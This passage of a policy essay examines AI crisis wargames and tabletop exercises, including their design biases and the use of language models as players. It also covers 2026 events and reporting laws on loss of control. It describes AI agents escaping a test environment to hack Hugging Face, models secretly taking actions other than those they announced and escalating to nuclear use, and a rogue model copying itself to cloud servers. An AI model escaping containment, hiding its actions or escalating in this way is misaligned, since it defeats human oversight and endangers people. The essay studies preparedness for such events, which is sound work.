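Other laws have since made some reporting compulsory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company checks each incident against its legal duties and, if required, reports it to the authorities by the deadline. The passage also mentions voluntary commitments but does not name CISA's playbook. The companies now have firmer obligations for the most serious incidents than the playbook could provide, but the playbook could still be useful for the many smaller incidents below the legal thresholds, such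 as a failed attempt to tamper with a model.

### A possible loss of control, seen from Washington

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI developer. Players then faced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the session, which took place alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington.

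Some players took roles in the CIA, the State Department and other parts of the US government, and others represented foreign actors such as China. The account doesn't mention anyone playing the AI company. If nobody did, the facilitator had to decide what the company knew and how much it would tell the government. A company player might have asked for a lawyer, insisted that the model was fine or offered to let government engineers in, and each would have led to a different crisis. In Intelligence Rising, company teams can withhold information from governments, though students and researchers usually play the executives.

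Having players represent China improved on RAND's one-sided design, but the scenario introduced so many problems that it would be hard to tell which one caused a particular decision. For example, players who failed to contain the AI may have been bad at containment or distracted by China.

Peter Huang, who took part, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. He doubted that anyone could write one to cover every possibility, and valued such workshops as a starting point. He may well have been right that no plan existed, but searching government plans would be a better way to check than running a crisis simulation. The institute concluded more cautiously that current models of crisis response "may not be equipped" for the speed and ambiguity of threats from AI, both of which were built into the scenario.

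OpenAI's response plan, described publicly a year later, fills only part of the gap Huang saw, because it covers what OpenAI's staff should do about OpenAI's own models. A CIA analyst who hears a rumour about another company's model would still need to know whom to call there and what that person is allowed to say.

### Executives in place of officials

RAND's April 2026 scenario replaced officials with business executives and civil society leaders, who have very different powers. A bank's chief executive can disconnect the bank's computers without the president's approval, but can't order another bank to do the same or negotiate with Beijing. The head of a charity has few computers to disconnect, but may be able to reach people who ignore official warnings.

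The most useful questions for a company therefore differ from those for a government. A cabinet can discuss which parts of the economy to protect first, while an executive needs to know how long the company can run without its AI systems, which customers would suffer and whether to act before the government gives instructions. Waiting may be the worst choice if the government is itself waiting for information from companies.

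Executives can also correct officials who, as they tend to in these exercises, assume that companies will help once asked. A power company and an AI developer may both want to cooperate but disagree about who pays if the developer shuts down a model that the power company relies on. Cabinet players can leave that question to the lawyers, but the two executives would have to settle it or at least find out that their contract doesn't cover it.

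Without officials taking part, however, the organisers have to decide how the government behaves, much as they do for China in Two Moonshots. Players will reasonably wait for the government if the briefing describes it as prompt and competent, but they will improvise if it is described as unable to act. In the second case, the organisers may conclude that business is more agile than the state.

People who play roles like their own know their organisations, which is a great advantage over analysts playing cabinet members. But they also have more to lose by being frank. For example, a competitor may be in the room when an executive admits that the company could not restore its systems for two weeks.

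## How the design of an exercise shapes what players do

Organisers make many choices before play starts, and each one pushes players towards some decisions and away from others. For example, the guest list matters because an executive may speak less freely when a competitor is in the room.

| Design choice | How it affects play | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is invited | Players can use only what they know and believe | Mostly Western players decided how China behaved in Intelligence Rising |
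| Which roles exist | Nobody defends the interests of a missing role | Two Moonshots had no Chinese player to object that the Americans had misread Beijing |
| What organisers withhold | Players spend their time on the missing fact, then ask for ways to find it | Players in Robot Insurgency wanted faster attribution after the organisers hid the culprit |
| Which options players see | People tend to choose from the list in front of them | The Robot Insurgency briefing mentioned a shutdown, and every group considered one |
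| How fast time runs | Players can't use remedies that are quicker or slower than a turn | A company in Intelligence Rising that wanted more tests had to wait two years |
| What counts as winning | Players take the risks that the scoring rewards | A team in Intelligence Rising gained nothing if a rival deployed AI safely |
| Who adjudicates | Players learn what works from the rulings | In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the facilitator decides how persuasive a superhuman AI can be |
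| What the sponsor wants | Organisers steer the exercise towards a product or a message | CISA announced its playbook before its exercises with companies were over |

Organisers can't avoid these choices. Reddie (2024), a wargaming researcher, calls them "hard (and imperfect)" and adds others, such as whether to use real countries. Inventing a rival state prevents players from applying their prejudices about China, but also from using what they know about it.

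### Bold players and repeat guests

Players tend to be more aggressive than real decision-makers. Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, says this is because nobody will die, no subordinate is there to protest at a dangerous order, and players don't have to live with the consequences after the last move. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) recalls that American players in Cold War games often lost groups of amphibious ships by leaving them in exposed positions.

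The last of his reasons applies to Intelligence Rising, where several teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. Organisers could weaken the effect by not telling players which turn is the last. The absence of subordinates matters more in a cabinet exercise, where a player can recommend disconnecting a city's water system without hearing from the engineer who would have to restart it.

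League and Dawson also think that games, unlike real life, strongly bias players towards action. The European officials in FlowGPT were an exception. They debated whether they faced a crisis at all, perhaps because real officials often have good reason to wait.

Inviting the same people to several exercises can also make a finding look better supported than it is. Rubel describes a military organisation that pooled the results of many wargames and gave more weight to whatever came up most often. It was mostly counting comments by senior experts, whom organisers tend to invite to one game after another. One person with a favourite theory could produce a "recurring" finding alone. Readers of AI exercises could allow for this if organisers reported how many players had attended an earlier run.

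### Rulings, dice and sponsors

Free adjudication lets a game's directors steer it. Rubel explains that if they need a situation to exist by a certain move, they work backwards and rule that the events needed to produce it happened. Such a game can still expose a flaw in a plan, but Rubel thinks it can't show who would win. The same would be true of an AI exercise if the facilitator made sure the rogue AI survived until the second turn.

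Fixed rules that use dice have a different problem. In a game at the Naval War College, a small Red force battered a larger Blue fleet by rolling a 1 or a 2 on a ten-sided die about five times in a row. The chance of five such rolls in a row is roughly 3 in 10,000. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player complained. Rubel sympathised, because organisers play most games only once, so they never see the thousands of runs in which the small force loses.

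The UK Ministry of Defence's advice not to smooth away bad luck suits someone testing whether a plan can survive misfortune, while Rubel is concerned with working out what caused what. His concern applies to the session in which Mowshowitz played OpenAI. The dice gave the AIs good values at the start, so a player who concluded that humanity can muddle through would have based that conclusion mainly on a dice roll.

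Sponsors and directors can also distort a game by simplifying whatever would slow it down. Rubel watched this happen in 2000 at the Naval War College's Global War Game, which put players on the brink of a war they had to fight fast to avoid heavy casualties. A few experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick and aggressive decisions. The players struck first and won decisively, and the official report praised the speed that computer networks had given commanders. Rubel thought the unrealistic political leadership invalidated that conclusion.

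AI exercises often remove delays that would slow a real response. Ten people in one room can agree in five minutes to isolate a data centre, but their departments might need a day to find out who owns it and whether the law allows them to isolate it.

Organisers may also ignore what a game reveals. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy played through its plan, and someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet during its raid on the island. The plan relied on surprise, and the planners had no time to start again, so they didn't even add more search flights in that direction. The American carriers did ambush the fleet. Rubel wants people with no stake in the result to analyse games, and notes that contractors hoping for another contract have a reason to tell sponsors what they want to hear. An AI company that rehearses in private and publishes nothing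 has no outsider to analyse its games.

### Why games are so convincing

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, attribute the power of a game to storytelling. Being unable to affect the events in a novel reminds readers that it is fiction. Players have to act on the events in a game, in front of other people and in someone else's role, so they suspend disbelief twice, first when they take on the role and again when they use it to move the story forward. Perla and McGrady call the result a "story-living experience" and think it prepares people for the stress of a real crisis better than reading a plan would.

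The story in an exercise combines a presented narrative, which the designers write, with a constructed narrative, which the players create through what they say and do. The distinction is useful when reading an after-action report, because players experience both as one story and may not notice afterwards which parts the designers gave them.

The psychological evidence for the theory is thin, as Perla and McGrady more or less concede. It includes an experiment in which students who read a suspenseful account of how George Washington became president took longer to confirm that he was the first president. The record of real games is mixed. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but a 2004 exercise by the Federal Emergency Management Agency did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

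Players can also learn something false from a convincing game. In June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played the president in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack, alongside former governors and officials. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infections, compared with 27 if each person infects three others. Nunn later told Congress that the country was unprepared and described the players as "desperate". He may have been right about the country's preparations, but the players' desperation came partly from the assumed infection rate.

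AI exercises contain similar assumptions, mostly about things nobody has measured, such as how fast AI improves once it does its own research, how well it can persuade people and how far rogue agents spread before anyone notices. Perla and McGrady suggest that Dark Winter could have put its players under as much stress with a smaller outbreak, for example among pregnant women. An AI exercise might likewise work with one compromised hospital network instead of a worldwide takeover of factories.

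They also warn against the "sanitary fantasy", in which designers leave out their own side's embarrassing failures. Their example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which few designers of a game about the Iraq war would have thought to include. A designer of AI exercises could avoid this mistake by having a minister leak the emergency plan, or an engineer delete the logs to hide an error.

### What one game can establish

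Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative" and, like the Ministry of Defence, doesn't treat it as a forecast. He thinks it is valuable for problems too poorly understood to calculate, and a loss of control over AI is such a problem. But he warns that a large and apparently successful game can produce "valid-looking garbage".

Some findings need much less caution. In one homeland security game, a state's emergency agency discovered that it had to request federal help formally and couldn't expect it to arrive otherwise, which was true however unrealistic the simulated disaster was. Rubel similarly points out that staff officers in a game really do pass messages to one another, even though the enemy fleet is imaginary, so observers can study how well they communicate.

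The same reasoning helps in interpreting the findings of AI exercises. If a senior official in the Dutch FlowGPT session didn't know whom to call at an AI company, that was a real gap in the official's knowledge. But an exercise reveals little about what the Department of Homeland Security knows if a junior analyst playing its secretary didn't know which pumping stations could be switched off.

Rubel would not count every exercise as a game. Wargamers use BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table", to describe a discussion that its organisers present as a wargame. If the only data are what the participants said, he thinks the results deserve less weight than a game's. RAND's Day After sessions would fail this test, because the players' recommendations have no effect on the second turn. Participants can still learn facts like the one the state agency learned, if the right people attend.

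Parson (1996), whose field is environmental policy, considers four uses of simulation games in *What Can You Learn from a Game?*. He finds them poor for experiments, because nobody can repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He also doubts they are good for teaching decision-makers about a problem. They have worked best for producing new ideas, and he sees promise in using them to combine technical, political and economic knowledge, though few people had tried this at the time.

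Parson's doubt about teaching is serious for games such as Intelligence Rising, which aims partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. A game can teach decision-makers about a problem only if its design captures something true, important and lasting that they don't already understand better than the designers. An AI researcher probably knows more than a minister about how models fail, but the minister may know far more about how quickly a government can act. Parson therefore considers a critical debrief essential, and wants players to be free to challenge the game's design as well as discuss their decisions. The China player in Gruetzemacher's online session did so by questioning the game's realism.

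### The case for many runs

Rubel advises against drawing conclusions from how often an event occurs across different games. In one of his examples, two games both end with the loss of several ships of the same type, but the umpires of the second game sank them on purpose to see how the staff would handle the reports. He would use each game to understand a different part of a problem rather than add up the results.

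Reddie proposes a different answer to the same difficulty. He told AFCEA, an American defence technology association, that researchers can't infer anything meaningful by combining a wargame about Vietnam with one about Korea, but they can play the same game many times and change one thing. He and his colleagues built SIGNAL, an online game about deterrence and escalation, for this purpose. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) made the general case for applying new technology and larger datasets to wargaming.

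Real crises are complicated but too rare to supply the data, a mismatch that Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues call the "complexity-scarcity gap". They propose using the results of many games played by people to build and test models of conflict. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, also recommend wargames for studying rare events, and discuss how to deal with recruitment, bias and whether results apply elsewhere.

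The main obstacle is the number of players needed. Suppose rapid attribution would reduce the share of groups recommending a military strike from 60 to 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, an organiser would need about 95 groups with rapid attribution and 95 without. At 12 people per group, that is more than 2,200 players, far more than RAND's whole AI series had used by October 2025. Detecting a drop from 75 to 25 per cent would take only about a dozen groups of each kind.

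War on the Rocks describes a compromise in which organisers run a few games with a change and a few without it. That is too few games for statistical analysis, but observers can still compare how the groups reasoned. Organisers can recruit thousands of people for an online game, but most of them won't be senior officials, and the rules must be simple enough to learn alone. Organisers therefore have to choose between having many players and having players who resemble the real decision-makers.

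### A crisis game with 214 experts

A game about a US-China confrontation in 2026 is the nearest thing to a controlled test of an AI crisis exercise. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran it for *Human vs. Machine*, with 48 teams each playing senior officials who advise the US president. The 214 players came from universities, the military, intelligence agencies and government.

In the first move, small Chinese vessels are harassing an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The group's commander wants to use a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire on its own. The president asks the team to put protecting American lives first, protecting the ships second and avoiding escalation third. The team has to recommend rules for opening fire and for using the system.

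The researchers randomly varied two facts in the briefing. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, and others read 95 to 99 per cent. The briefing also described the crew as either well trained or partly trained in using the system.

In the second move, the president switched the system on regardless of what the team had recommended, and it killed Chinese fishermen. Some teams then learned that China wanted to exploit the crisis, and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo. The teams chose their response from a list that included diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and an attack.

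China's attitude affected what the experts did, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. If accuracy really had no effect, that is surprising, because a system that misjudges up to 30 threats in 100 is much more dangerous than one that misjudges 1 to 5. Experts may pay little attention to technical details during a crisis. If so, designers of AI exercises should worry less about the model's exact abilities and more about how they describe the other side.

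These results call for caution for two reasons. If the teams were evenly divided, each comparison had about 24 teams on either side and would fail to detect a change from 40 to 60 per cent about 70 per cent of the time. The two descriptions of China also differed in more than attitude. In the hostile version, China claims control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, while in the milder one, the vessels have withdrawn from around the carrier group and ships can move freely again. Teams may therefore have responded to the worse situation rather than to China's attitude.

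The list of options also affected what the researchers could measure. They counted nearly every response in the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and deterring China to preserve the status quo. Only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalation. They acknowledge that this classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another, so it would be a mistake to quote the results as the share of experts who "chose aggression".

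### Language models in the same crisis

Lamparth and colleagues then gave the game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, a single model wrote the whole conversation of a six-person team and the team's decisions. The researchers simulated 80 games for each set-up, more than the human experts had played in total.

Like the experts, all three models responded to China's attitude but not to the system's accuracy. Crew training affected only GPT-3.5's choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions as often as the humans did, within the margin of error. GPT-4 matched the humans on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were not better stand-ins for people.

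The simulated officials also argued much less than people do. Each typically made one short speech and agreed with the others, even when the instructions called for discussion. The researchers call this pattern "farcical harmony". Longer conversations still led to more aggressive decisions and more actions, although nothing in the crisis had changed.

The researchers also told the models that every member of a team was a strict pacifist, or that all were aggressive sociopaths. This made no significant difference to the decisions. An organiser therefore couldn't have used these models to find out whether diplomats would handle a crisis differently from generals, which is one of the main things the choice of players affects in a human exercise. Newer models may follow such descriptions much better. An organiser who wants an AI to play Beijing, as in Red Kraken, can check this quickly by giving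 it two opposite characters and seeing whether its moves change.

Human players are sometimes more aggressive than models. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a similar crisis in the Taiwan Strait, with one committee of humans and another made up of GPT-4. The humans were consistently more aggressive, according to the National Security Institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report on Findings* (2024). Because there was only one committee of each kind, the result may have depended on who was on the human one.

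Enthusiasm for AI in wargames has grown. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US defence research laboratory, found in a test that a language model could do the work of the analyst who writes battle plans for a military simulation. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) urge caution in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the crisis game with 214 experts, told the Hoover Institution that she had published a definition of wargames that requires human players. By that definition, a game between models is a computer simulation.

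Readers can also infer too much from a large number of runs. Eighty games with one model are like eighty interviews with one person, so they show precisely how that model behaves in that game, but not how officials would behave.

### Whether escalation comes from the model or the game

Two 2026 experiments with newer models produced very different amounts of nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack.

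League and Dawson cite Payne's finding that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model in those games ever gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. In League and Dawson's own simulated border crisis, the AI players avoided war until one side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms.

Payne's results also show how much a deadline can matter. In open-ended games, Claude Sonnet 4 won every match and GPT-5.2 lost every one. In games with a time limit, Claude won a third of its matches and GPT-5.2 won three quarters. Payne reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. Testing only one kind of game would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Each model played only 12 matches against its rivals, so the percentages are rough, but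 the reversal is large.

Human players may react to deadlines differently. But AI exercises for people often set very tight ones. In Two Moonshots, for example, China has 12 months to reach AGI. Organisers rarely try a version without the deadline.

There are two main explanations for the escalation. Ankit Panda and Reddie, whom League and Dawson cite, blame the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson suggest the game's objectives are responsible. They say they can't tell which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It began without set goals, and players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

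The earlier results from Lamparth and colleagues suggest that both explanations are partly right. In the same game with the same instructions, GPT-3.5 was 23 percentage points more likely than GPT-4 to recommend firing on the Chinese vessels. The instructions also had an effect, as GPT-3.5 was 17 points more likely to recommend firing when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives.

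Researchers could separate the causes in newer models by running a crisis with and without an assigned goal, and with either a menu or a free choice of moves, which makes four versions. Running each version 50 times with each of three models would take 600 games, which is affordable with AI but would be impossible with cabinet ministers. If the assigned goal led all three models to use nuclear weapons, designers would have good reason to check the goals they give to human players too.

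The best use of AI players for organisers of human exercises may be to test briefings before inviting officials. Organisers could run the scenario a few hundred times with AI players and look for a briefing that leads to the same decision whatever else they change. They would still need human players to find out whether the briefing or the model caused that result.

### When the scenario becomes the evidence

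*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticizes how exercises are used after they end, and better experiments would not answer that criticism. Sean Lawson, who writes about cybersecurity policy, was responding to Curi's report that AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. He thinks American cyber policy has followed the same script for thirty years. In that script, someone imagines a disaster, assumes that the public will panic, and predicts that Washington will act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens officials into acting sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario, and the fact that serious people are rehearsing for it, as evidence of the threat.

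Lawson traces the "day after" idea to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND later used the phrase for its exercises, including a 1996 scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson writes that the United States is now at war with Iran and that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

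Lawson also compares these exercises to content marketing, in which a company publishes something that looks like research to sell a product or an idea. He thinks AI companies' intended audience is Congress. He accepts that planning for disasters is important and that political scientists have made wargaming more systematic, but he thinks appeals to fear often backfire on the people who make them.

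Some evidence suggests that fiction can influence government budgets. Perla and McGrady recount that President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about bioterrorism, around the time of a White House wargame on the subject in March 1998. He called a special cabinet meeting in April and then asked Congress for an extra $294 million for counterterrorism. They tell this story to praise narrative, but Lawson would presumably see it as a warning, because neither a novel nor a wargame can show how likely an attack is.

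Organisers can fairly defend an exercise by saying that it isn't meant to show how likely a disaster is. Perla and McGrady recommend exploring events by their consequences instead of their probability, because people dismiss unlikely disasters too easily. Smith and colleagues said they had chosen to focus on the risk of a loss of control in Robot Insurgency. But this defence doesn't help a government decide how much to spend. A finance minister choosing between a rogue-AI team and flood defences needs to know how likely each disaster is, and an exercise about only one of them can make it seem more urgent.

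They can also reply that Iran's failure in 2026 is little evidence about AI. An exercise set around 2000 was not a forecast of a war 25 years later, and AI agents did break out of a test environment and into another company's servers in July 2026. That incident makes drills for small escapes easier to justify, but it is much weaker support for a scenario in which agents take over factories around the world. Organisers who use it to justify such a scenario would be doing what Lawson describes.

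Companies have a harder time than research institutes answering the charge that their exercises are marketing, because companies have products to sell and laws they want to influence. But institutes also compete for funding and attention, and a frightening exercise attracts more of both than a dull one. Publishing the rules, the briefing and the list of funders would let outsiders judge whether the charge is fair.

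Organisers could also design exercises that might end reassuringly. In some sessions, the suspected rogue AI would prove to be a faulty backup, and players who had ordered widespread shutdowns would have to explain why. In others, existing safeguards would stop the attack on the first day. Surveying players before and after each version could test Lawson's worry that two hours of invented events make a real crisis seem more likely.

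## Decision-making gaps that recur, and the outside evidence for them

Players in several exercises found that governments lacked the same few things. This agreement may reflect real weaknesses in government or only the habits of the people who write the scenarios, since an exercise's design can produce its findings. Evidence from outside the exercises can help tell the two apart.

Six gaps come up more than once in five RAND exercises: Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise, Viral Uplift and FlowGPT.

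| Gap | Players raised it directly | Players raised something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| No quick way to establish who or what caused an incident | Robot Insurgency | Viral Uplift |
| No agreed point at which an incident becomes a national crisis | FlowGPT | Viral Uplift |
| No independent means of assessing a model | Robot Insurgency, FlowGPT | Two Moonshots |
| No selective way to shut systems down | Robot Insurgency | FlowGPT |
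| Dependence on what developers choose to disclose | FlowGPT | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots |
| No ready channel to rivals | Robot Insurgency | FlowGPT |

Players directly raised one of these gaps in two of the five exercises, and each of the others in one at most. Even on the looser count, no gap appears in more than three. The published takeaways are short, so organisers may have left some points out. Agreement between runs of the same exercise is stronger. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted faster attribution, selective shutdown and a channel to China. Shamir and colleagues list the crisis threshold among the issues that dominated all three FlowGPT sessions.

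### Shared methods and shared authors

The five exercises are not independent of one another. They all use the Day After format, which reveals gaps more readily than strengths, and some share staff. Smith worked on the Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots reports, and Chessen worked on the Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift reports.

Repeated reports of a gap are stronger evidence when they are independent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is an even chance that a government lacks some capability, and that players would report the gap 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because the exercise format encourages them to report gaps. One report raises the probability that the gap is real from 50 to 60 per cent. Five independent reports would raise it to 88 per cent, but if the other four only repeat the first, it stays at 60 per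 cent.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran its April 2025 exercise separately from RAND, but its conclusion that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for AI is too general to confirm any specific gap.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study that did not use role-play, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Both findings match what officials said in FlowGPT. But this is also a RAND study, and two of its authors, van Soest and Zakaria, later co-wrote the FlowGPT report, so FlowGPT's organisers probably expected the threshold problem before the exercise.

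The officials may still be right. If Germany had an agreed threshold for an AI crisis, at least one of the 15 to 20 senior officials in the German session would probably have known.

### Planning without predicting the crisis

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026) examines what a government would have to be able to do across many possible crises, without estimating which is most likely. It notes that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

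One case they mention is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Their method would treat it roughly as follows. The details and ratings here are invented.

1. **Choose varied scenarios.** The researchers cover four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each threat they pick three features with two values each, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The escaped copy could fill the slot for concentrated access, tangible harm and no self-improvement.
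2. **List capabilities.** Each capability combines an action with a target. "Contain" plus "computing power" here means ordering the cloud company to cut off the rented machines.
3. **Find the earliest useful moment.** The researchers go through the timeline and ask whether the need has arisen, whether a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and whether the action would still reach its target. In the first hour nobody has noticed the copy. On the second day the developer reports it, and the answer to all three questions is yes. By the fifth day there are copies in several countries, and the order no longer reaches them all.
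4. **Rate the capability.** Cutting off the machines on the second day would be very effective, would have no substitute and would do little harm to anyone else. But the government couldn't do it without preparation, because no law lets it give such an order within a day.
5. **Apply a decision rule.** A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects. A stricter rule counts only those that could change the course of the crisis.

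In this example, the government lacks a legal power, which it could create without knowing whose model might escape. The first step is meant to prevent a lopsided list. Twelve of the 15 planning scenarios the US government once used for this purpose were about terrorism, so the resulting capabilities were skewed towards it.

The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities. The research team assigned the ratings itself, at most two per capability in each scenario. It judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance, and that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. Coordination ranked highest under most decision rules. Under the stricter rule, however, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing deployed AI. A government that concentrates on committees and contact lists may therefore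 be well organised but unable to contain a deployed AI.

The researchers consider these results tentative. The results are also not fully independent of RAND's, because the team took some of its capabilities from earlier response plans, including one by Boudreaux and Vermeer, who also worked on Robot Insurgency. The events of 2026 are a better test.

### Finding the source of an attack

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. KQED, a California broadcaster, reported that this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. About 700 agents took part, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local.

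The players who complained about slow attribution were therefore right that it can take days, even when a cooperative developer has the logs. A hostile state would not volunteer the answer. But Hugging Face's defenders shut the attackers out without knowing who they were. Attribution matters most for responses aimed at someone, such as sanctions or a military strike, and less for the "no-regret" defences that Robot Insurgency players also proposed.

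### When an incident counts as a crisis

Governments can't easily agree on a threshold for loss of control while they disagree about what the term means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) compares definitions. The International AI Safety Report's definition implies that people have no clear way to regain control, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. If an AI agent escaped and its developer stopped it three days later, the event might count as a loss of control under the EU code but not under the report's definition.

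Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios and placed them on two scales: how much harm they cause and how hard that harm is to stop. This led to three degrees of loss of control:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than US agencies require for a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
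- **Strict loss of control:** permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

The scheme would help officials avoid "crying wolf" over small failures, which is one of Apollo's worries. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a deviation. But officials can measure damage only afterwards, and a bounded loss of control may look like a deviation for the first few hours. A threshold for calling the cabinet would have to depend on something visible earlier, such as whether the agents are still spreading.

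California already has a legal threshold for reporting an AI incident, though not for declaring a crisis. SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, has applied since January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The law firm O'Melveny explains that a loss of control qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring can qualify even if no one is injured.

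At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. So the law did not require OpenAI to report an attack by 700 agents on another company. Meanwhile, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Two weeks later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

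The FlowGPT officials wanted a threshold, but California's experience shows that a threshold can be too high to help. Lowering California's would bring in more reports of minor incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to read them all.

### What governments can find out for themselves

New reporting laws narrow the disclosure gap, but mainly for the worst incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois has also enacted one. The EU's AI Act has required reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems since 2 August 2026. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

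California also requires large developers to report some risks before anything goes wrong. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is useful because a law about released products might have missed the July agents, which were running inside OpenAI. But the company still does the assessment and writes the summary, so officials would be relying on its judgement, as they did in FlowGPT.

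The public learned the details of the July attack from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators, not from a mandatory report. This supports what players said about depending on developers, but also counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. A company with more to hide might have said nothing, and Hugging Face could have spent much longer looking for the culprit.

Government institutes that test models do the most to close the assessment gap, because they can look for dangerous capabilities before a release instead of relying on the developer's claims. The UK has such an institute, which helped to organise FlowGPT, but the players came from three other countries, so their complaint is little evidence of what Britain can do. But Somani and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently in a test than in use, and that anyone can modify an open model afterwards. Officials also can't tell from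 a good test result in March what several hundred agents are doing in July.

According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, reporting laws assume that the government receiving a report can work out the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. Even a well-written report won't help much if the office that receives it can't do any of these.

### Switching off only what is dangerous

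The nearest real case to a government-ordered shutdown came in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to cut off every user of two models. This restricted access to a product, so it didn't test whether a government could disconnect only the riskiest machines, as Robot Insurgency players wanted.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) mentions several proposals, including a bill that members of the House of Representatives unveiled in July to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. A switch at the developer would not shut down stolen copies or help a minister find out which hospitals depended on the model.

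Apollo's playbook has a less dramatic remedy, which is to decide before deployment what each AI system may access and give it only the permissions its task requires. An operator that wrote these permissions down would also have much of the inventory that Robot Insurgency players lacked. Stix and colleagues also call for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect. No event in 2026 showed that a government could carry out a selective shutdown across many companies, so this gap remains the least tested of the six.

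### A line between Washington and Beijing

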